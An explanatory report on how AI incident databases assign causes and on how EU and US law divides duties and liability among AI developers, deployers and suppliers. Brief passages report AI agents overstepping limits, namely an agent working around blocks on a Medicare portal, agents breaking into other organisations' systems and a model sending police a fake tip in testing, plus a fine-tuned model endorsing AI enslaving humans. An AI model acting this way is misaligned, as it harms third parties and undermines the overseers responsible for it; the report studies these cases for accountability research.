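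Jiao and colleagues attribute 779 of their 1,331 incidents to how people deployed, designed or governed a system. In the largest group, with 398 incidents, people used AI in ways that violate expectations about safety or suitability for children. For example, a chatbot that Snapchat added to its app discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. One could also call this a model error, since the chatbot produced output that Snapchat did not want. Another 227 incidents involved breaking rules, and 146 involved designs that encourage people to rely on a system too much or treat it as human. That leaves at most eight incidents in which inadequate oversight was the main cause.

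The count of eight is almost certainly too low, because each incident is assigned only one cause. In 2025, a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues classed this as a reliability failure, so it counts as a model error. They judged that the error was ordinary and that the procedure around it made it severe, noting that nobody had to confirm the alarm before police responded. The totals leave out contributing failures such as this missing confirmation.

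The two people who coded the incidents often disagreed at first. They scored 0.67 for agreement on the main cause, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers usually want 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions. The totals for the broad groups may be more reliable than that score suggests, because the coders had most trouble telling broken expectations from broken rules, and improper use from malicious use, and each pair falls within a single broad group. A more serious limitation is that Jiao and colleagues did not record who developed or deployed each system, so their data cannot show how often several organisations shared a duty.

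### Blaming developers by survey

One study appears to measure developers' responsibility directly. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) examined 214 workplace AI incidents and concluded that 83.6% happened because the AI system did not suit workers' needs. They attributed about three-quarters of the resulting task failures to developers.

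The researchers asked 202 workers which traits an AI system should have for tasks they knew well, using 12 pairs of opposites such as imaginative or practical, and fast or explainable. A language model then read news reports about each incident. A mismatch counted as a cause if the model judged that the system had shown the trait workers did not want, and that the incident would not have happened if it had shown the opposite one. This is a reasonable test for a contributing cause, although the model inferred what would have happened from news reports. Two researchers checked a sample of its answers and mostly agreed with them.

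To decide whether developers were at fault, the researchers surveyed 197 developers about the same tasks. They attributed a failure to developers if those surveyed also favoured the trait that had caused it. The paper puts developers' share of task failures at 73.6%, but its own counts (293 of 378) give 77.5%.

These 197 people had not necessarily worked on any of the systems in the incidents. The method therefore shows that developers in general have different preferences from workers, but the claim that those preferences shaped a particular product is an inference. The method does not show what the product's developers knew, whether they had a duty to ask workers, whether a manager overruled them, or whether a deployer was at fault for buying an unsuitable system.

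Much of the 83.6% probably consists of model errors described as mismatches. The most common mismatch, present in 58.8% of the task failures, was a system that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". In legal research, the usual problem was that the system was "imaginative", meaning it invented court cases. An invented court case is a model error by any ordinary definition, and developers of legal software are unlikely to have wanted it.

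Two of the incidents that the researchers read closely are more informative. Amazon's software dismissed delivery drivers mainly on measures such as punctuality, with little human involvement, even when traffic or bad weather had caused the delays. An engineer said the benefits of the programme "far outweigh the collateral damage". A clearer list of duties would not have changed this deliberate trade-off. In the other incident, an automated system gave field technicians wrong instructions that nobody could override, and the team in charge of automation could not turn it off. The people who saw the problem lacked the power to fix it, as Thompson observed of many organisational disasters.

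### No column for unclear responsibility

Neither these classifications nor the other main schemes include unclear or shared responsibility as a cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) divides those other schemes into ones that record why an incident occurred and ones that record what harm it did. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes of both kinds, but its editors have not applied any of them to every incident.

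*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a scheme for classifying causes called Goals, Methods and Failures, which relates a system's purpose and methods to technical causes. Another scheme, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has three fields. According to the AI Incident Database, these record whether a human, an AI system or something else was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset built from news reports, limits the first field to "AI system" or "human" and gives each incident only one answer per field. Anyone coding the Arkansas case under RiskNet's version would have to choose between the software and a person, although both contributed.

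The MIT AI Risk Repository publishes a tracker that uses a language model to label the whole database under the MIT scheme. By these labels, people intentionally caused about half of all reported incidents, and only 2% of incidents arose before deployment. The 2% figure is weak evidence of whether developers test their systems properly. If a developer skips a test and a patient is harmed a year later, the incident would presumably count as post-deployment.

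The MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline* shows that the share of incidents due to weak or unreliable systems fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share that people caused intentionally rose. Model errors did not necessarily become less common. If a database gains 100 incidents from unreliable systems every year, and scams rise from 100 a year to 300, the share from unreliable systems falls from 50% to 25% even though their number stays the same. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents.

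Other classifications give more weight to human causes. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which covers privacy and ethical incidents, attributes many of them to poor organisational decisions and failure to comply with the law. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which most incidents arose from the way people interact with AI systems. These categories are only rough proxies for diffused responsibility and could overstate or understate it. A single identifiable manager can make a poor decision, and a person can misuse a system even when everyone's duties are clear.

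Aviation has a better model in its Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes. The system records causes at four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that made them more likely, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. For the Uber crash, an investigator using it could record the driver's distraction, the failure to review footage of drivers and the company's decision to cut the crew to one, without one cause replacing another in the data.

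Such fields would be easy to add to an AI database but hard to fill in. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that the researcher Carl Macrae could identify 24 sources of risk in the Uber crash because public investigators had examined it in detail. Most incidents in the database have only news coverage, which rarely reports who was supposed to run a test.

### Why the shares can add up to more than 100%

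Better records would still not allow anyone to divide harm between models and people, because, as at the eye clinic, the same harm can be preventable by either. In the Baltimore case, a more accurate detector would have spared the student, and so would a person who looked at the image before police responded. Each could have prevented all of the harm, so the preventable shares add up to 200%. A scheme that records one cause per incident attributes 100% of the harm to the detector and none to the missing check.

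The same thing happens across a database, as in this invented set of 100 incidents. Here, "a check" means a review by someone who knows it is their job and has the time and information to do it.

| Kind of incident | Number | Would a perfect model have prevented it? | Would a check have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error that a check would have caught | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Model error that no check would have caught | 20 | Yes | No |
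| No model error, but a check would have helped | 25 | No | Yes |
| Neither | 15 | No | No |

Perfect models would have prevented 60 of these incidents and proper checks 65. Doing both would have prevented 85, because either one alone would have prevented the 40 in the first row. Coders who may name only one cause will attribute 60% of incidents to model errors if they always name the model for those 40, and 20% if they always name the missing check. This choice could partly explain the large gap between Hoffmann's figure for AI failures and that of Jiao and colleagues, although the two studies also cover different incidents.

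The shares can also add up to less than 100%. Suppose the eye clinic's tool misses a patient's disease, and the clinic would have sent the result to an old address anyway. Correcting only the model or only the address would prevent none of the harm, but correcting both would prevent all of it.

Remedies are also imperfect, so their value depends on how well they work as well as on how many incidents they could reach. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study avoided 31 of their tool's 92 errors, or about a third. Suppose nobody had reviewed the output in any of Hoffmann's 89 AI failures. Adding reviewers who did as well as those physicians would have prevented about 30 of the failures, and developers would have needed to remove a third of the errors to achieve the same result. This estimate probably overstates the benefit of adding reviewers, because some of the 89 systems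 already had them.

Another difficulty is that a successful check leaves no incident to record. The medical device reports include only 11 near misses, in which someone caught a problem such as a miscalculated dose of insulin or radiation in time. Nobody knows how many others went unreported. Suppose clinics with clear duties catch nine in ten of a tool's errors and clinics with vague duties catch half. Patients at the clinics with vague duties would suffer five times as many harmful errors from the same tool, yet a database might label every one of those errors an AI failure and leave no record of the vague duties that let the extra ones through.

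To detect an effect of diffused responsibility, researchers would need to know how many organisations use a system, how they divide duties and how many errors each lets through. Incident databases contain only failures, so researchers cannot use them to compare organisations in this way.

### Who answered afterwards

Incident records are more useful for studying what organisations do after a failure. Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database and sorted them by whether the developer and deployer were known.

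The developer and the deployer were the same organisation in almost 45% of the incidents, and were identified as different organisations in a little over a quarter. Diffusion of responsibility between a developer and a separate deployer cannot explain the first group, although it could still have occurred within the organisation or between it and its suppliers. These proportions are based on what journalists could find out, so they would leave out any model supplier not named in the news.

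The database's editors have marked reports as responses since 2023. They intended the label for public statements by the developer or deployer, but they also applied it to reactions from victims, parents and lawmakers.

| Developer and deployer | Share of all incidents | Share of the 48 incidents with a marked response |
|---|---|---|
| Same organisation | 45% | 33% |
| Both unknown | 9% | 29% |

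Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Where both parties were unknown, about 80% of incidents involved deepfakes, and other people responded, often because victims had no one to hold to account. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, parents organised, police investigated and legislators proposed new laws. Richards and colleagues add that public debate about deepfakes focused on the people who made them and paid little attention to social media companies, whose anonymous accounts help hide those people.

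Of the 163 reports that editors had marked as responses, only five were official statements that the responsible organisation had volunteered, and even those contained little about what had gone wrong. Some organisations blamed others when journalists asked. When journalists accused Sports Illustrated of running articles by invented authors, its publisher said that a supplier had assured it that humans had written the articles. After a sepsis prediction tool made more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said that customers could adapt the tool to their own practice.

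These replies resemble the attitudes that Widder and Nafus heard from engineers, but they are weaker evidence of diffusion. A company defending itself has a reason to blame a supplier or a customer, whatever it believed beforehand. Showing that diffusion contributed to the sepsis errors would require evidence that the developer and the hospitals had each left local testing to the other.

Richards and colleagues found no responses from large technology companies to incidents in which outside businesses had deployed the companies' language models, although the companies did respond to some similar incidents involving their own products. Using an intermediary might therefore reduce the pressure on a developer. However, the comparison rests on only a few incidents, and a developer may reasonably think that the business running the service should speak first.

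News coverage sometimes criticizes the manufacturer, though the idea of a moral crumple zone might suggest that it would always blame the person at the controls. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car, one journalist asked why the company could sell a system it admitted was unfinished. Richards and colleagues noticed this kind of criticism particularly in coverage of crashes involving emergency vehicles.

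Responses look much more common in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, for which Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 9,705 incident reports from three databases. The model found at least one response in 71% of the reports. The researchers counted actions by anyone, including lawsuits, police investigations and advice to users, so this figure does not contradict the small number of official statements. They also found denial common enough to need its own category, and argue that it can prolong harm by delaying information that regulators and the public need. Their data record only what people reportedly did, and do not show whether any response prevented similar incidents.

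### Does safety belong to the model or the whole system?

The way researchers classify incidents reflects a wider disagreement about what makes AI safe. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that AI safety practice wrongly treats the model as the sole cause of its failures. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which commit them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. The frameworks cover models that evade control, undermine safeguards or pursue goals of their own. But Singhal writes that a model's judgement comes from the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for testing it. On this view, a model that "goes rogue" has broken a limit that people set, in a situation they did not foresee.

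Singhal distinguishes safety from security. An international standard defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on society's values. The engineer Nancy Leveson describes safety as a property of a whole system, never of one component. Security means enforcing a policy that its owner has written. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but whether people get shot depends on laws, training and norms. Singhal classes the frameworks as security because the developer chooses which risks to track, sets the limits and decides whether its own safeguards are enough.

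Singhal worries that the machine is blamed instead of the people and companies behind it, which is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone.

Singhal's essay allows that a model may cause harm, and even act autonomously, without being the sole author of that harm. The essay is therefore consistent with two recent incidents that seem to count against its argument. Nobody is known to have told OpenAI's agent to get round the blocks on the Medicare portal, and the OpenClaw agent's user denied ordering the attack on Scott Shambaugh. People gave both agents their tools and did not supervise them enough. But naming those people does not explain why a model works around a barrier when it could stop, and developers need that explanation to make the next model less likely to do it.

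An experiment that Singhal cites shows the difference between responsibility failures and model errors. After researchers trained GPT-4o on a narrow set of insecure code, it gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. It is clear who chose the training data, but that does not explain why the effect spread so far beyond code or how to prevent it, which are questions about the model.

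Singhal also observes that every copy of a model has the same defects, so one flaw can reach every deployment at once. This is as good a reason to work on the model as it is to have independent checks further down the chain, because one repair can also reach every deployment. If ten thousand clinics use a model that misreads a common condition, one correction by the developer is likely to cost less than ten thousand better checks. The case for checks by clinics is stronger if the problem is one clinic's old cameras, which the developer may never hear about.

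More than half of the incidents in Hoffmann's sample involved no AI failure. This seems to favour looking at the whole system, but the counts don't settle the question, because many of those incidents were deliberate misuse. A developer can sometimes prevent misuse by changing the model, for example so that it refuses to produce fake nude images, so the best place to prevent a harm may not be where it began. Hoffmann cautions that such changes have limits. A model cannot reliably tell a phishing email from an honest one, so blocking phishing emails may also block honest ones.

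The claim that frameworks treat the model as the "sole author" is too strong, because the developer is responsible for testing the model and adding safeguards. Singhal acknowledges these duties and accepts that safeguards on the model are necessary, but leaves open how effective they are. The complaint that the developer judges its own work is more persuasive. This would remain a weakness even if the frameworks described every risk correctly.

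Singhal also proposes that incident reports should record who made the decisions, as well as what the model did. For the Medicare breach, this would mean naming who let an agent without the usual safeguards reach outside websites, and who was supposed to be watching it. OpenAI could identify these people from its own records, but a volunteer working from news stories could not.

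## Laws that divide duties and liability

Lawmakers can require a party to prevent a harm, and courts can make a party pay for it afterwards. Either should reduce diffusion of responsibility, but different legal tools cover different parties, as a hypothetical case shows.

### One harm and six legal tools

A pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. A vendor built the chatbot on a large technology firm's language model. A customer asks whether she can take a common painkiller with her blood thinner, and the chatbot tells her it is safe. She spends a week in hospital with internal bleeding, and her losses come to €40,000.

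| Legal tool | What it does | Who pays the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Duties by role | Lets a regulator fine a party that neglects a duty attached to its role | Nobody, because the fine goes to the state |
| Negligence | Makes a party pay if it took too little care and so caused the harm | Any firm she can prove was careless |
| Strict product liability | Makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, however careful it was | The vendor, and the model firm if the model was defective |
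| Joint and several liability | Lets her collect the full sum from any one of the liable firms | Whichever liable firm she chooses |
| Contractual disclaimer | Lets firms agree in advance who bears a loss | The same firm as before, but it may be unable to recover the money from its supplier |
| Bar on blaming the machine | Stops a defendant from arguing that the AI system acted on its own | Nobody, unless she also proves negligence or a defect |

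Negligence is hard for the customer to prove because the firms hold the evidence. If the model firm warned the vendor that the model misses drug interactions, and the vendor never tested for them, the vendor was probably careless, but the customer may never find out about the warning. A court might also decide that none of the firms was careless if each did roughly what its competitors do.

Under strict liability the customer does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but she still has to show that the product was defective, and it is uncertain whether bad advice counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective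 product, because the mistake was in the advice and not in the physical paper. The pharmacy's lawyers could argue that the chatbot's answer is like that column, while the customer's lawyers could argue that the software malfunctioned.

Joint and several liability matters most when one firm cannot pay. Suppose a court puts the pharmacy's share of responsibility at 50%, the vendor's at 30% and the model firm's at 20%, and the vendor is bankrupt. If each firm owes only its own share, the customer gets €28,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect all €40,000 from the model firm. Even if the model firm recovers the pharmacy's €20,000, it still pays €20,000, two and a half times its own share of €8,000.

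Disclaimers change what the firms pay each other. If the vendor's contract limits its liability to a year's fees of €6,000, a pharmacy that pays the customer in full can recover at most 15% of the loss from the vendor. Although the customer is paid, the vendor then has much less reason to test for drug interactions.

### Duties by role in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or serves as a safety component of a regulated product. The eye clinic's tool would probably qualify, but the pharmacy's chatbot probably would not unless it counted as a medical device.

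artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* page lists the duties of the provider, which at the eye clinic is the vendor. It must meet the Act's technical requirements, run a quality management system, put the product through a formal assessment before sale and correct faults. The European Commission's *Article 26* page does the same for deployers. Together they cover most of the ways the eye clinic could miss a diagnosis.

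| Problem at the eye clinic | Vendor's duty | Clinic's duty |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reads dim photographs badly | Test the tool and describe its limits | Make sure the photographs suit the tool, as far as the clinic controls them |
| A result is wrong | Design the tool so that a person can understand and override it | Choose overseers with competence, training, authority and support |
| The same error keeps occurring | Correct the tool | Monitor it, report a risk to the vendor and regulator, and suspend use |
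| Someone later asks what happened | Keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

This division is sensible because each party gets the tasks it is better placed to do. It would also have helped in Arkansas, where the agency would have had to tell the software company and stop using the care algorithm once it had reason to think the algorithm was putting people at risk.

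The human-oversight rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page divides the work similarly. The provider builds safeguards into the system or specifies safeguards for the deployer to carry out. The overseer must be able to interpret the output, override it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias. This is more realistic than simply requiring a human in the loop, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. The trials of human review suggest that overseers often miss a substantial share. "Necessary support" in Article 26 could include enough time per case, but the text doesn't mention time.

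When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately verify the match. Separate verification addresses the weakness in the English-test case, where the software's flag may have swayed both reviewers. However, EU or national law can waive the two-person rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

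### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on all the provider's duties without building anything. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which then remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

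An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants could be in the last position. The eye clinic might be in the second if it retrained the tool on its own photographs, but it is unclear how much retraining counts as substantial. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on that question and on duties along the supply chain.

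The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Amendments adopted in 2026 specify that this help includes technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The eye clinic lacks this information about dim photographs.

However, the original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with a provider's duties but no right, under this rule, to the documents it needs to perform them.

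A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the suppliers of its models and other parts on the information and access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The rule gives a small vendor a legal reason to ask a large technology company for its test results, but little bargaining power over the details.

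None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Under the 2026 amendments, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the delay does not solve the underlying problem because the amendments leave excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

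### The new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, might help the pharmacy customer recover money for hospital bills, which a fine under the AI Act would not pay. The directive treats software as a product and covers products that firms put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026.

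The manufacturer of a defective product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a component that made it defective. A firm also counts as a manufacturer if it sells the product under its own name or substantially modifies it outside the original manufacturer's control. If the pharmacy presents the chatbot as its own product, it could be liable alongside the vendor and the model firm.

Several provisions make it harder for these firms to escape by pointing at one another:

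- They are jointly and severally liable to the injured person, and no contract can reduce what they owe her.
- A manufacturer's liability does not shrink because someone else also contributed to the harm, although it may if the injured person was at fault.
- If she presents a plausible case, a court can order a firm to disclose evidence, and it will presume a defect if the firm refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The firm can then try to disprove it.

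At the eye clinic, the vendor could not reduce the compensation it owed a patient by blaming the clinician who missed the tool's error. This removes one benefit to the vendor of putting a person in a moral crumple zone, though the clinician's reputation might still suffer.

The directive also addresses part of the problem Matthias raised with his example of an adaptive lift that changed its own settings. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effects of the product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control or by the lack of updates needed for safety. It can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers don't fully understand why language models behave as they do, so courts may hear this defence often.

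The directive has other large gaps. Companies cannot claim under it, and individuals can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that it does not cover money lost through an AI agent's mistakes, and that JPMorgan leaves such losses with its clients. A manufacturer is exempt if it never put the product on the market or into service, which could exclude damage an agent does during internal testing. An organisation that only uses someone else's product, as the eye clinic does, is not liable under the directive. A patient who thinks the clinic was careless has to rely on national negligence law.

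The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made carelessness easier to prove in such negligence claims, without making anyone liable for harm they had taken proper care to avoid. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025), after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree. Parliament's internal market committee had already called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file.

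The argument resumed in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes and said that the rules should cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act does not compensate victims, and many of its rules do not yet apply.

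Even the Product Liability Directive will take effect at different times in different countries, because a directive generally binds firms only after their country has written it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* tracker counted three countries that had finished doing so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had prepared drafts. The Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament when the public consultation closed on 12 November 2026, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

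### Air Canada and Google

Courts have begun to reject the excuses that the chatbot was responsible and that the user should have checked. Accepting these excuses could leave a victim with nobody to sue.

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about flights. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the same website stated that he could not apply afterwards, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

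The tribunal said Air Canada's position implied that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and called this a remarkable submission. The case is famous for this argument, though the wording was the tribunal's. Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the correct policy through a link in the chatbot's reply. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a company's website was accurate and another was not.

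*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 German ruling that Google is liable for the AI summaries it shows above search results. Google argued that users could check the summaries themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court disagreed and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Experiments on human review support the court's scepticism about checking, since even physicians accept many wrong answers when they come with a citation.

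The ruling could be expensive if it stands. Schneier combines an error rate of about 10% with 5 trillion searches a year to get 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Most errors do no harm, but some do. Schneier mentions the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

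Neither case addressed how to divide responsibility between firms. Google both developed and deployed its system. Air Canada was the only defendant in its case, so the tribunal did not consider whether any supplier of the chatbot should share the cost. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The rulings suggest that the pharmacy customer can probably sue the business whose website gave the advice, but it remains unclear whether the vendor or the model firm will ever have to pay.

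### Lawsuits instead of rules in the United States

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars them from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that their conduct did not cause it or that another party was more at fault. In the pharmacy case, the model firm could argue that no reasonable developer would have predicted the chatbot's answer. That might persuade a jury for much the same reason that the autonomy defence would have. The customer must also still prove negligence or a defect. The law is most useful when several defendants each blame the machine, because they must then discuss what people did.

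The Trump administration has favoured lawsuits over new regulation. As Stanciuc reported in October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". After Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing, the White House's Super Intelligence Force also told companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

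Relying on lawsuits works only if existing law makes someone liable. The main US law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that agents might do things that would be crimes for a human while "no one could be liable under current law". His warning concerns more than criminal law, but a victim could still sue for negligence if the developer had ignored an obvious danger.

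Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gaps:

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developers, and deployers under separate provisions | Harm from defective design, failure to warn and similar faults |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill on AI agents | Developers | Failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills |
| Trahan's draft bill | Developers | Harm, even if they took reasonable care |

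The AI LEAD Act comes closest to addressing the whole supply chain. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* text covers both developers and deployers, and it has a section on unconscionable limits to liability, a response to contracts that push losses onto weaker parties. According to a summary by the committee's staff, claimants would have four years to sue after discovering a harm and its cause, and states could keep stronger protections. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the wider economy.

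None of these proposals has become law. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Deployer, developer or both

Lawmakers disagree about who should carry most of the duty. The argument for placing it on the deployer is that the deployer chooses where to use the system and can see the customers. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, recounts that New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners they could take a cut of workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. Nobody at City Hall wrote those answers, but city lawyers could have asked the chatbot fifty common questions before its launch. Three Harvard researchers whom Farrar interviewed compare such systems to pet dogs, whose owners are responsible for what they do.

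Schneier also points to a company's liability for what its human writers, doctors and sales agents do at work. He argues that if the company could avoid this liability by replacing them with AI, the law would reward it for using the less accountable option.

A deployer may be unable to fix what it has to pay for. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), points out that the firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, and concludes that placing the full burden on any one party would make it liable for things beyond its knowledge and control. (Microsoft, which supplies AI to many such firms, funded the research.) In principle a deployer could pass the cost to its suppliers through its contracts, but the pharmacy with a €6,000 cap cannot pass on much.

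Developers can change the model itself, and one fix reaches every customer. Strict liability would also affect how widely developers sell their models because, unlike a negligence rule, it would make even careful developers pay for accidents that happen despite their precautions.

But a developer that pays for harm in settings it cannot see may restrict its model too broadly, for example by making it refuse all questions about medicines. This would protect the customer with the blood thinner but deprive others of correct warnings. Deployers might also become careless if they expected the developer to pay. Developer liability therefore works better for faults in the model than for a pharmacy's decision to let the model answer without a pharmacist.

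Liability can also drive suppliers out of a market. After the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt around 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material, and large suppliers became reluctant to sell to implant makers. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that new patents for implants then fell substantially, while the suppliers' own innovation in materials did not. Implants were a tiny market for companies like DuPont, so they lost little revenue by stopping sales. A model developer might similarly drop small medical vendors and keep its larger, safer customers. However, the study measured patents, and some of the lost implants might have been dangerous.

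Compliance also costs small firms more per customer, because much of the cost is fixed. If assessment and documentation cost €200,000, a vendor with 1,000 customers needs €200 from each of them, and one with 100,000 customers needs €2. The Product Liability Directive gives small software firms some help by letting a larger manufacturer that builds their code into its product agree by contract not to reclaim its losses from them, but the injured person can still claim against the small firm.

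Open-source developers often have no sales over which to spread costs, and they may not know who uses their code. The directive exempts free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) shows that the AI Act also exempts many open-source systems, but not high-risk ones. Under the directive, a company that builds exempt code into its own product is liable for defects in the whole product, so the victim still has someone to sue. This seems a reasonable compromise because stricter duties could drive volunteers away, but it doesn't help a person harmed by an agent that an anonymous hobbyist runs at home.

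The remaining option is to make several parties responsible at once, so that their duties overlap where there might otherwise be a gap. Reed and colleagues favour a version in which the regulated business that uses the AI remains primarily responsible, and its suppliers have duties that match their contribution to the risk, their knowledge and their ability to prevent harm.

Overlapping duties also have drawbacks. Three firms may pay for three audits of the same chatbot, each may insure against the same accident, and they may spend years in court deciding how to divide the damages. If all three have the same vague duty to "ensure safety", the volunteer's dilemma can return. This danger is smaller if each firm has its own task and a court can check whether the firm did it. For example, the vendor would test for drug interactions, the pharmacy would check a sample of real conversations each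 week, and the model firm would have to disclose known failures. One firm's neglect would then be visible even if another firm's check prevented the harm.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares liability with two alternatives, immunity for firms that accept safeguards such as outside audits and funds that compensate victims without determining who was at fault. A fund would help the pharmacy customer fastest, but if every firm paid the same contribution regardless of its safety record, no firm would save money by being more careful. Under immunity, a firm that has passed its audit may have little reason to look for hazards the auditor missed.

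### New York's hiring-audit law

Most of these laws are too new for anyone to know whether they work. An exception is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants must have the tool independently audited each year for bias based on sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. These duties fall on the employer, as the deployer, although the tool's vendor may hold most of the data.

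For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law, since some may not have used such a tool. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualifies. An employer can conclude that it owes no audit because a recruiter makes the final choice, even if the recruiter nearly always follows the software. Outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, which is why Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

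Enforcement was also weak. The city relied largely on complaints and received only two in two years. Rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they were never told about. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of 32 companies the city had already reviewed. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance, compared with the one the city had found.

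Neither study measured whether hiring became fairer. Local Law 144 does not require an employer to stop using a tool after publishing an audit that reveals serious bias. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, so an employer with bad results has a reason to keep them private and risk Local Law 144's fine of at most $1,500 per violation.

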